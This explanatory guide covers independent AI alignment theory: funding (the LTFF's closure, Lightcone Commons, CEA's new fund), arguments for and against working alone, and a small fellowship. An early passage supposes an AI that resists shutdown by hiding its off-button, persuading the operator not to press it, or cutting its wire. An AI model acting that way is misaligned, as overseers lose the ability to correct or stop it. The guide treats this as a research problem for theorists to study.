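# Practical advice for independent researchers in AI alignment theory

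## What independent alignment theory is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves and adjust the training. Alignment theory relies mainly on argument, definition and proof. It needs little equipment, so people can do it without joining a laboratory or a university. Some do, living on grants that often last no more than six months or a year. Other researchers have written advice for them, and funders have published their impressions of how such work usually goes. Most of this writing is personal testimony or judgement, with little systematic data behind it.

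Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies, usually mathematically, what goals, agency, optimization and world models are. (A world model is whatever inside a system represents its surroundings.) One of its standard problems concerns a shutdown button. Suppose an AI system always picks the action with the highest expected score, and it scores N if it finishes its task and S if someone presses the button. If p is the probability of a shutdown, the expected score is pS + (1 − p)N. When N is larger than S, the score rises as p falls, so the best action may be to hide the button or talk the operator out of pressing it. When S is larger, the system does best by getting itself shut down at once. Setting S equal to N removes p from the expression. The system then gains nothing by interfering with the operator or by keeping the button working, so it would cut the button's wire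 if that saved a little effort. The theorist tries to find a scoring rule that avoids all three problems, or to prove that under stated assumptions no such rule exists.

Theorists can dispute even the terms of that question. One may object that real systems do not maximize a score, while another may accept the set-up but doubt that a proof about it would apply to a neural network. Researchers call such a field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because its members do not yet share problems, methods or standards of success. A doctoral student in an established branch of mathematics inherits open problems and can usually tell whether a proof settles one, but a researcher in agent foundations often has to argue first that the problem is worth stating.

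### Working without an institution

An independent researcher is self-employed, usually paid by grants, and sets their own agenda without a manager or supervisor. A doctoral student may have almost as much day-to-day freedom, but answers to a supervisor and must eventually satisfy examiners. A fellow on a mentored programme has guidance for a few months. The best-known such programme, MATS, pairs technically qualified people with an experienced mentor who helps them write a research paper. A hobbyist also has no supervisor, but has no grant to account for and can stop without losing an income.

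People move between these positions. The Long-Term Future Fund was the main funder of independent alignment researchers until this year. In late 2024 it reported that more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to it for money, and that many of these applications were competitive. So many people work independently between a fellowship and a job.

In this field, "independent" can also describe research organizations outside the AI companies, with directors and colleagues. Geoffrey Irving uses the word this way in *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the UK government's AI Security Institute. He argues that independent research has far more scope than he once believed, because safety teams inside AI companies try only a fairly narrow range of strategies. This is a reason to do theory outside the companies, but not necessarily to do it alone.

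A department or company laboratory provides more than a salary. A supervisor or the team's existing agenda gives a newcomer a question to work on. Conferences, annual reviews and thesis committees set deadlines. Colleagues criticize ideas early, often without being asked, and referees criticize them later. Journals and examiners set a standard for what counts as finished. Someone, usually the supervisor or the head of the team, has the authority to decide that a project is not working and should stop.

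Independent researchers have to choose questions that nobody else has vetted, set deadlines that nobody enforces, and find critics who have no obligation to help. They also have to judge alone when their work is fit to publish, in a field without agreed standards, and when to stop a project that may be their source of income. Funders take on little of this. They read a proposal at the start and perhaps a report at the end, and their reviewers may have only a few hours a week for it.

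### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as one of the EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds now housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The LTFF's remit was humanity's long-term future in general, but in its last years most of its money went to reducing risks from AI. Researchers and others with jobs elsewhere ran it part-time, generally for three to ten hours a week.

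In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. The success rate nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%, while the number of applications quadrupled. That was generous for a small-grant programme. For comparison, *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or about 6%, in a programme open to many kinds of projects. The LTFF's decisions became slower as it grew. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, but the mean over the fund's history to that point was 54 days, because a few people waited much longer.

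According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants over its whole life, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 a grant. The fund treated about $100,000 a year as a typical stipend, so the average grant would have supported one person for about five months. An anonymized list the fund published of grants it had narrowly accepted or narrowly turned down includes a similar case, a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research. These totals don't separate theorists from experimentalists, or from the many people the fund paid to retrain or start organizations, so they don't show how much went to alignment theory.

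The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stood out for its willingness to make small grants, at any time of year, to people without an academic post. In a 2024 account of its own role, the fund described the alternatives. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area (since renamed Coefficient Giving), tended to make AI safety grants in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions, far more than one person needs. Government and company schemes came and went, often with large minimum grants. Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund, did handle small requests, but applicants had to make their case in public with no guarantee that a donor would look at it. The fund also estimated that $1 million a year, split about equally between career transitions and established researchers outside the large laboratories, would support only two to five full-time independent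 researchers. The account was an appeal to donors, so its writer had good reason to stress the gap, but the arithmetic is simple and gives an idea of how few people such funding can support.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, speaking for himself and noting that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it. Other grantmakers had by then set up large programmes in technical AI safety, career transitions and policy, so there was less of a gap for the fund to fill than in 2017. He and the other managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views about research, since they spend little time in contact with the work itself, yet handling many small applications requires full-time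 staff. The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because, in Parikh's view, its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

Another reason directly affects independent researchers. A charity can easily pay another charity, but a grant to a private individual raises legal questions about whether the money serves a charitable purpose. Parikh lists grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy among the unusual kinds that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. He writes that over time he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. The fund had sometimes looked for other ways to get grants paid. EA Funds' *December 2021* report lists $50,000 for the alignment research of John Wentworth, a well-known independent theorist, which the managers recommended to a private funder instead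 of paying from the fund's own donations.

Any guide that names the LTFF as the place to apply is therefore out of date. Of the roughly $3.7 million that was left, the managers are spending three-quarters on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and a quarter on a seed grant to a new fund at CEA. Where applicants had agreed to sharing, the managers copied almost all live applications to Lightcone Commons, and those applicants should have received an email about it.

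### Where an independent theorist can apply now

CEA's new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds invites applications at any time. Individuals can still apply, as can new organizations and existing organizations with a new project. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and the team expects to make few above $300,000. CEA is trying to reduce the legal friction that wore down the LTFF's managers.

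Individual theorists are eligible, but the fund was not designed mainly for them. It was founded on the argument that a great deal of philanthropic money from AI fortunes is about to arrive and that the field has too few organizations able to spend it, so early grants should help people start more of them. Someone who asks for a year to think about the off-switch problem would not be starting an organization. However, EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and counts on a few large successes, which suits speculative work. The fund is still small, with about $1 million in seed money. That would pay for ten person-years at $100,000 a year if all of it went on stipends, and the fund is trying to raise several times more. EA Funds has promised a first quarterly report, with figures on response times, before the end of 2026. It also plans to publish breakdowns by cause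 area and grant size, which should give a first indication of how much room there is for research by individuals.

Lightcone Commons, by contrast, is a marketplace in which several donors decide at once. Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure also runs the discussion forum LessWrong, launched it in the summer of 2026. Donors read applications themselves or rely on evaluators, people with a record of judgement in the field, who earn 2% of the money they direct. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and says how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Each donor ranks evaluators, projects, or both in a similar way. When two donors want to fund the same project, Lightcone Commons divides the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

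Suppose a theorist asks for $90,000. A donor with $3 million to give would pay up to $60,000, and a donor with $1 million would cover the full amount. They split the first $60,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $45,000 and the smaller $15,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $30,000 alone. Nobody can veto the grant, which matters for work that few people are equipped to judge, because one convinced evaluator with a large enough budget can fund a proposal that doubters on a committee might have rejected. The evaluators confirmed at launch include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of agent foundations began, so a proposal in that area should reach someone who knows the subject and may also know the applicant. One person who replied to the Long-Term Future Fund's closing notice observed that in such a small field, many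 recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people making the grants, which is awkward for a newcomer working alone.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. It closed to applications on 23 August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report of what it funded. The report is worth reading before writing an application. Further rounds are planned every three months, each closing about two months before its results, so an application sent in December 2026 would get an answer in late April 2027. For people who cannot wait, donors can give chosen individuals a budget to make immediate grants, and the next round repays that budget if it funds the same project.

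The form is short. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can revise their answers after submitting them. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the donation and passes it on. This addresses at least part of the legal problem the LTFF had. Some donors can also make grants that are not legally charitable. People in Russia and India will probably not get paid, because Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send money there.

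Beyond these two, someone with no employer has few funders to choose from. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with £27 million from governments, companies and charities. In its first round, it chose 60 grantees from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported in March that a second round would open in the summer, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. The lower end of that range would suit one person. But the programme counts its applicants by institution, so it may well expect an institution to hold the grant, and an unaffiliated theorist should ask about eligibility before drafting a proposal.

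FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says it supports independent researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, which rules out a theorist whom no such expert knows. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing power and office space, with priority for people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Its last deadline was 31 October 2026. The programme favours "AI-first" projects, so pure theory may be a poor fit.

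Much of this money has a common source. Donors had tentatively pledged roughly $24 million to Lightcone Commons' first round, including about $15 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One of the people he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but an independent theorist who takes no salary from an AI company could still lose their income when AI shares fall, and has no employer to help make up the loss.

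## The case for working independently

The best-known argument for doing alignment theory without an employer comes from the theorist John Wentworth. His *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) addresses people with strong technical training who might leave a job or a university for this work. Wentworth uses "independent" to mean working out one's own research agenda, not just being self-employed. He sets aside mentors' programmes and work for alignment organizations because they don't require this, even though people on those routes may be self-employed on paper.

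### Wentworth's argument from missing frames

Alignment researchers lack answers, and Wentworth thinks they also lack the right frames, meaning ways of posing the problem that tell them what to look for. In 2021 he described alignment as mostly a problem that had not happened yet, about technology nobody had invented, which people still wanted to solve in advance. Finding the right frame is therefore a central part of the job. Senior researchers and organizations have already committed to strategies built on existing frames, which he is fairly sure are not enough. So the field needs people without such commitments, who can survey the whole problem and decide for themselves what the main difficulties are.

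Working independently could change how a theorist approaches the shutdown button problem. A theorist whose team studies scoring rules will look for a better one, while an independent theorist can spend a year asking whether a score is a sensible way to describe the system at all, without first persuading a manager.

Wentworth argues mainly from his own experience. He credits much of his insight into agency to systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he advises newcomers to use whatever knowledge others in the field lack. He also quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss. But those writers addressed rival schools as much as nature. Wentworth accepts that independent researchers face the same problem, since they must put a lot of effort into explaining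 their approach before anyone will fund it or engage with it.

The terms he described no longer apply. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had a decision within a month. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received his first grant about a year later. Money was so plentiful that he guessed most people with clear answers to the Hamming Questions (what are the most important problems in your field, and how will you solve them?) would get funded. He and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed grant applications, expected to rank proposals very differently but to agree on which ones deserved money, because funders had enough at the time to back ideas they thought plausible but probably wrong. Today the LTFF has closed, and a decision from Lightcone Commons takes months.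 These changes don't affect the argument about frames, but his promise that many postgraduates and adjunct professors could earn more on grants may no longer hold.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth wrote that his hope of seeing a paradigm form was "basically dead". He blamed selection, which he argued fills the field with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces something small but tangible, so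 he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

This weakens the earlier case for independence. Alice has no employer to push her towards easy work, but she may still give up, or her funders may see no output and stop paying. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly a physics postdoc's technical ability and giving them a community largely separate from the existing field. He pointed to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an early example. One reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was people sensibly prioritizing problems they can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Wentworth chose not to argue in that essay that most alignment research is misdirected, and referred readers to other writing instead. Anyone who doubts that claim can accept his account of selection and still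 think Bob chose well.

### Benson-Tilsen's more demanding version

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) is for people who want to work on what Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers the hard part of alignment, which is how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so that it does what people would want. He tried to solve this problem for about a decade, including a period at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote the piece in a day, and he warns that it gives no evidence and does not represent a consensus.

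He thinks the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that outsiders such as funders cannot easily judge the value of work on them from what is written down. Minds are large and interdependent, and people lack the concepts to describe much of what goes on in them, so a researcher who sticks to neat experiments and mathematics will miss most of what matters. One of his examples is what values are. No dataset would settle this, and he thinks most existing discussion asks the wrong question. People who work on such problems can expect less money, mentorship and collaboration, and fewer research positions. This reason for independence differs from Wentworth's, because even an open-minded institution may have no post for someone whose problem it cannot assess.

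Wei Dai makes a related case in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He argues that if company leaders and policymakers understand that a problem is unsolved, they will probably hold an AI system back until someone solves it, so solving it brings the system's release forward. But they may release a system despite a problem they fail to notice. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those that leaders can easily understand, has low or even negative expected value. This conclusion depends on leaders actually holding back, and a company that fears losing to a competitor may not.

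Benson-Tilsen's other main concern is deference, which means taking a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. He tells newcomers to assume that they already defer on many important questions. Deferring is normal and often necessary, but people can spend years building careers on assumptions they never examined. He advises studying what others have learned while gradually testing it. He also warns against raising easy doubts, such as asking what "alignment" even means, to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to explain.

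*Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) lists the harms of deferring to others. One is that a group counts the same evidence several times. Suppose a careful check of a claim gives the right answer 70% of the time, and a newcomer starts with even odds. If five researchers check separately and all endorse the claim, the odds in its favour rise to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If one checked and the other four deferred, the odds are only about 2.3 to 1, yet the newcomer sees five people agreeing in both cases. A group whose members defer to each other also tends to leave the same possibilities unexplored, which is the harm most relevant to a field without a paradigm.

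Benson-Tilsen gives his own work as an example of deference. When people asked him around 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, he gave a chain of reasons about what it would reveal about possible AI systems. In *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he himself knew mathematics. Nobody can investigate everything, so he suggests that people at least say when they are deferring, which lets others examine the original view. Dai objected that anyone planning a career in the field could have become an expert on its main strategic questions first, and that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were visible at the time. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a whole career to investigate.

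Dai also asked whether people had deferred because an organization that Yudkowsky founded was paying them. Benson-Tilsen said that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer. This suggests that deference comes mostly from admiration and a natural wish to agree with one's group. If so, resigning from a job will not end it, because a self-employed theorist still reads the same forum and hopes for approval from the same few people.

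Benson-Tilsen doesn't urge his readers to make the attempt. He thinks that stopping research into more capable AI matters more, and that finding ways to raise human intelligence would be a better use of effort. He advises those who go ahead to avoid unnecessary sacrifices and to make sure they can quit without ruin. He would much rather hear someone say that the sacrifice is too great than see them take a loosely related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard part. He accepts that many people may not be suited to the work. He also doesn't think that agent foundations as usually practised is the answer, because most of it would help only after a very long time. He compared reaching aligned AGI to reaching the moon from ancient Greece, and most agent foundations to the work of mathematicians whose ideas would eventually lead to calculus.

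One of Benson-Tilsen's readers pointed out that if the problems are illegible, so is a newcomer's ability to solve them, and that most people who believe they have big ideas are wrong. Someone capable from another field might therefore have to spend years on conventional AI research to prove their worth. Benson-Tilsen agreed and had no solution. He thought the obvious test would be to pay newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years. At $100,000 a year, that would cost $100,000 to $400,000 a person, well above the LTFF's average grant. The Transformative AI Fund's typical limit would cover only the first eighteen months.

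### Starting beside a paid job

A cheaper test is to start in one's spare time. Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they find a job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, write about it, and increase the hours if they make progress. That is about 260 hours a year, or six and a half full-time weeks. He doesn't know whether it has worked for any of them, though he and at least one other person reached MIRI by a similar path. In some of those cases, the person was an ordinary software engineer or a graduate student. He suspects that a job in AI safety is worse for this purpose because people absorb their employer's opinions, but he calls this speculation.

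Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way a human brain does, has described this kind of start in more detail. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while he had a full-time job and children, and at first hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He also prepared an introductory talk and gave it to one audience. His first original ideas were bad, but he had others and wrote about them for roughly a year before applying to the LTFF. The fund rejected him but told him what was missing. Because he still had a job, the rejection delayed him without threatening his livelihood. The advice was hard to follow in the time he had, and he was still working through it a few months later when another funder, who had seen the forwarded application, offered him a grant. Byrnes recommends this gradual entry, though he also calls such hobbies exhausting.

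Wentworth also thought it helped to ease into the work, and he had written on LessWrong before he resigned. But his enthusiasm worried one commenter, who had once longed for the title of independent alignment researcher and the life he imagined came with it. The commenter wrote that such people may not have enough savings or family support for the risk, and that feeling humanity's future is at stake makes it harder to decide calmly. Another reader, who had just resigned with about three years of savings, proposed an eight-week trial. Wentworth thought that was short for someone who still had to learn the background, and suggested twelve to sixteen weeks.

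Byrnes, Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen all found someone to pay them. People who tried independent research and went back to their old careers had less reason to write about it, so these three accounts are weak evidence of a beginner's chances.

### Founding an organization instead

Someone who wants both freedom and colleagues could start an organization, and the Transformative AI Fund is keen to support people who do. But doing so can use up a founder's savings and time, as it did at Coordinal Research. Its founder left a job in machine learning after a MATS fellowship in 2024 to build a platform on which AI agents would run safety experiments. The company raised $125,000 from an investor in 2025. The founder estimated that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest could not pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. The founder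 drew on savings at about $5,000 a month while waiting for grant decisions, parted from two co-founders within about four months, and spent much of the remaining time on company administration and fundraising. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and the founder wound the company down.

Coordinal was an engineering venture, so theorists starting an organization would avoid its computing bills and most of its software work. They would still have to find compatible partners, handle contracts and taxes, and keep raising money for more than one salary. Coordinal's founder now thinks that independent funding with a loose affiliation might have been better than an organization, because it would have involved much less administration. This is one tired person's judgement about one failed company, but it is based on experience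 of running an organization.

### Working alone or choosing one's own agenda

Wentworth's premises support a narrower conclusion than his advice to work independently. If a field lacks good frames, it needs people who are free to choose their own problems and methods. Self-employment is one way to get that freedom, but some institutions grant it too. Newton, for example, was a professor at Cambridge when he published his theory of light.

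Byrnes is a present-day example. Since August 2022 he has worked at the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit backed by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he says he is still working on the danger that concerned him as a hobbyist in 2019. He expects someone to eventually build AGI with a learning method like the brain's, which he thinks differs from the one behind today's language models. Few others in the field plan for this. At the start of 2025 he decided that neuroscience was yielding less than before and turned to the alignment problem directly, where progress was so slow that he compared it to wading through mud. That year a coworker, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in one of his drafts, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole piece. He had gained a critic while keeping his own agenda. But Astera hired him after three years of public writing,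 so a beginner could not count on the same offer.

Comparable posts exist, but they come with conditions. Astera's *First Residency Cohort* (2024) offered about 20 people a salary of $125,000 to $250,000 for a year's work on a problem they chose, provided they moved to Emeryville, California, and created something of public benefit. MATS has launched a residency that supports ambitious research agendas for 6 to 24 months. The Obelisk team in Astera's *AGI Program* does not have to raise money, make a profit or publish. However, it is trying to build AGI with methods inspired by neuroscience, so anyone who joins gives up some choice of method and goal.

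Wentworth no longer works alone either. He and a collaborator named David share a line of research despite the absence of a paradigm. The 2024 edition of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, describes three or four months they spent trying to turn their theory into a product. In the 2025 edition he writes mostly as "we", and says that they are looking for their next foothold in an area that is still "wide open, very exploratory".

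Solitude may still have some value of its own. Colleagues who talk every day can settle on the same assumptions too early, which is the danger Benson-Tilsen sees in deference. But an independent researcher depends on funders, who want some sign of progress before they renew a grant. Wentworth's Alice, with nothing to show for six months of funding, would be in trouble, though she could have kept working on her problem if she had a salary and no duty to publish.

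## The case for making independence temporary or joining a group

Byrnes had been writing publicly for three years when Astera hired him to pursue his own agenda. Most people who consider working alone are at a much earlier stage. Several researchers and funders would prefer them to treat independence as a step towards a job, or to work alongside others. They mostly don't dispute that the field needs new frames, but they doubt that a typical newcomer on a six-month grant will find one.

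### Hobbhahn's paradox

*Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes an apparent paradox, which suggests that hardly anyone should work independently. Independent researchers have to set an agenda, carry out the research, keep themselves working and notice their own mistakes. If someone can do all this, an existing organization will often want to hire them. If they can't, their independent work will probably be poor or slow, unless they have a mentor or unusual talent. A doctoral programme or a company team usually teaches these skills along the way, whereas a grant only pays for the time.

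Marius Hobbhahn was then a doctoral student who had done alignment research alongside his PhD for about a year and was about to spend six months on it full-time. He had talked to many people considering the same step, but he gives no figures. He describes his own experience as great, though he had a university place to return to, which many independent researchers lack.

Hobbhahn thinks the paradox has many exceptions and gives five situations in which independence makes sense. The most obvious is a side project, or a project between two jobs, by someone who already has research experience. Another is work on an agenda that no existing group pursues, if a funder finds it convincing. His example is Wentworth, and he adds that such people should eventually mentor others, since an agenda worth funding is probably worth more than one person's time. Independence also suits people who don't want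 a full-time job, and people preparing for a job when there are too few openings. Finally, some people prefer it, perhaps because they want to live in a particular place. Byrnes replied that this had been his reason, since he didn't want to move to another city and few if any of the organizations that might have hired him accepted remote workers.

The shortage of jobs is the most damaging exception, because it means a rejected applicant may still be ready for the work. Hobbhahn later founded Apollo Research and saw the shortage as an employer. He guessed that two to twenty times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure was for people who would be useful within a month, and the higher one was for those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He concluded that the field needed more organizations. He saw independent research as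 a temporary solution for a small group, since hardly anyone with a family or an established career would accept the risk.

The paradox is probably even weaker for theorists. Employers want people who can advance their employer's agenda, and few have an agenda in agent foundations. A capable theorist may therefore find no suitable job, while an equally capable experimentalist has several to choose from.

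Hobbhahn advises people to decide first whether their goal is research, which aims to find something new, or upskilling, which aims to make them better at research. When he talks to people who are considering independence, they often realize that they mainly want to understand and replicate existing work. A commenter called Jozdien learned this by trying to produce something entirely original without the background to tell what was new or which parts would be difficult. Jozdien learned some useful lessons from the attempt, but found it discouraging and put off doing more for a long time.

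### How a grant usually goes

Hobbhahn also describes what he thinks is the usual course of an independent project. Someone excited about alignment sends a funder a proposal for a research idea. A reviewer with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and approves the grant. The researcher makes some progress, then hits obstacles that are larger than they first seemed, and reduces the scope to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher turns to a minor part of the original question. That part is going well when the money starts to run out. The researcher writes up the unfinished work, gets some encouraging comments, feels dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

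In alignment theory, a researcher might propose to find a scoring rule that solves all three problems with the shutdown button. Six months later, the write-up might cover only one of them, for an imaginary system that makes only two decisions.

Hobbhahn blames the lack of structure. Newcomers may not realize that they can arrange criticism, collaborators and deadlines for themselves, or may feel too junior to ask. He recommends that they write a two- or three-page plan, show it to someone senior before starting, and commit from the outset to publishing something. He also thinks joining a group or programme with overlapping interests is "almost surely better" than working alone. Because independent researchers get no degree at the end, he suggests they decide early what their work should prove about them. Someone who wants a job after six months, for example, might aim to show that they understand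 the frontier in one area and can add to it.

The sketch is Hobbhahn's impression, and he doesn't estimate how many grants fit it. Doctoral projects shrink too, but a student usually has years to recover and a supervisor who has seen it happen before. Hobbhahn worries more that the field will offer independence to everyone its organizations have no room for. Some would waste their talent, and others might have such a bad experience that they give up on AI safety.

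### What the funders thought

Adam Gleave, a part-time manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), expressed a similar view in the fund's *Ask Us Anything* (2020), an online question session. He said he tended to think it was hard for people to do great work independently. He was open to funding independent work, but he wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant well. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established organizations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers.

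Gleave did like short grants that help people move into a job. He argued that employers avoid risky hires because firing people harms morale and supervising them on probation takes time, so they turn down some candidates who might be excellent. A grant gives these candidates time to build a portfolio, which makes the next employer's decision easier.

He was hesitant about a large share of the field working alone for the long term, because he saw huge advantages in an organization's structure and mentorship. If organizations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. He thought most AI safety organizations could expand by only 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly, so a team of 20 could add two to six people. His median guess was that this growth would outpace the growth in new talent within three to seven years, or between late 2023 and late 2027. The share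 of MATS participants applying to the LTFF suggests there was still a queue in late 2024.

Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build support for independent researchers, challenged Gleave in the Long-Term Future Fund's session. She argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about whether the applicant could have done well. Gleave largely agreed, and another manager, Asya Bergal, gave this as one reason she was excited about independent work. But Gleave still thought working alone was much worse than working for an organization, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career. He said that online forums helped, and that he would be more enthusiastic about long-term independence if there were flourishing communities of independent researchers. Linsefors answered that the field already had proof that independence could work,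 because the founders of the existing organizations had had no AI safety mentors. She described an organization as "just a crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". However, her examples are all people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried.

The following June, Oliver Habryka, who was also a manager of the fund, had a longer argument with a reader called xccf in the comments on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (Vollmer, 2021). The reader complained that the managers were sceptical of independent researchers. Habryka denied it, saying that almost no other funder he knew of had supported as many. But he called independent research "a pretty big trap" for some people. He thought it would waste their abilities and might leave them with bad experiences, so he wanted to consider such applications carefully. He didn't explain how to recognize these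 people, so the warning is hard for applicants to use.

His critic replied that the same worry should make a funder five to ten times as hesitant to pay for graduate school, which takes five to ten times as long and may do more harm to students' mental health. Habryka answered that he was more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but not by that factor. Many students leave a doctorate that doesn't suit them, so he didn't think the risk grew in proportion to its length. He also believed, without having counted, that the LTFF supported many fewer people through graduate school than through independent research. The critic accepted the point about leaving and suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. Habryka thought the fund had done so a few times.

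So Habryka himself was not inconsistent. But his critic was right that the risk of working alone matters only relative to what the person would otherwise do. Gleave compared working alone with a place in a good organization, which many applicants could not get. Their alternative might be a doctorate, or an ordinary job with a few evening hours for alignment.

They also disagreed about who should make the comparison. Jonas Vollmer, who then headed EA Funds, thought the LTFF's highest-rated grant had gone to independent research. Even so, he understood the managers as wanting to avoid paying people to work alone when they might do much better in an organization. The critic found this paternalistic, since applicants know their own psychology and interests far better than a busy grantmaker. That is true, but grantmakers have at least read reports from people who have worked alone for six months,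 which a first-time applicant has never done.

### Objections to solitary study

One independent researcher, who had quit a job and studied for six months before starting, commented on LessWrong that few other fields expect people to go off on their own and be productive, and suspected that people get more done in organizations and groups. The comment also predicted that newcomers who discover how hard it is to work without feedback will drift towards experiments on small models, where there are tools and earlier studies to follow. Theorists can't do that without changing fields. A faulty definition doesn't crash the way a faulty program often does, so its author may rely on it for months.

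Another commenter objected to advice on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should save money, leave their jobs and study AI risk full-time. This route selects for savings, exceptional motivation and the ability to endure long isolation, none of which has much to do with research talent. It may exclude people who become depressed when they work alone on a frightening problem, or who are at first more interested in the intellectual puzzle than in the danger. Newcomers also miss the many ideas that researchers share only in conversation. They take a personal risk for the benefit of others, and the commenter thought the community could easily reduce that risk.

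The commenter admitted stating the case more strongly than they believed it. The person who had posted the advice replied that it was meant for a few people, not as a plan for the whole field. The advice meant taking time to understand the problem, not writing papers alone. Mentors were scarce, so for now the field had to favour people who could work things out for themselves.

### Dovetail, a small group in agent foundations

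Small groups now provide some of the community that Gleave had in mind. One unusually well-documented example is Dovetail, an agent foundations group founded by Alex Altair, who had worked at several companies but never in academia. He first led a project at AI Safety Camp, where participants join a research project for a few months, and in September 2024 he advertised his own paid fellowship.

Altair (2025) writes in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a participant from the earlier project became the fourth fellow. He turned down people who had little interest in agent foundations, whose research interests were too far from his own, or who knew too little mathematics, as well as some who were too advanced for him to help.

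The LTFF provided $60,000. Altair paid four part-time fellows $25 an hour, which came to about $24,000 by mid-February 2025. That covers about 240 hours each, or roughly 18 hours a week over three months. He spent another $3,840 on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and a set of recorded talks. The total of about $28,000 was well below the LTFF's average grant of $42,000, although it included nothing for Altair's own time.

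The fellows met as a group every week and shared a chat server with a few outside researchers. They also began organising their own meetings to read papers and textbooks. In three months they published four articles explaining existing research, two with small original results, and two that set out new ideas not yet in mathematical form. They wrote no academic papers. Altair says this is because three months is too short to produce useful results in agent foundations. Some similar programmes do lead to papers, but he thinks these mostly come from quick experiments on small models or from projects led by someone with an established body of research.

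Altair also accepts some of the blame. He had produced no result of his own in three years of research and could not keep up with four people's technical work. Dovetail therefore gave its fellows company, a shared agenda and regular conversation, but less expert supervision than a strong university department would have.

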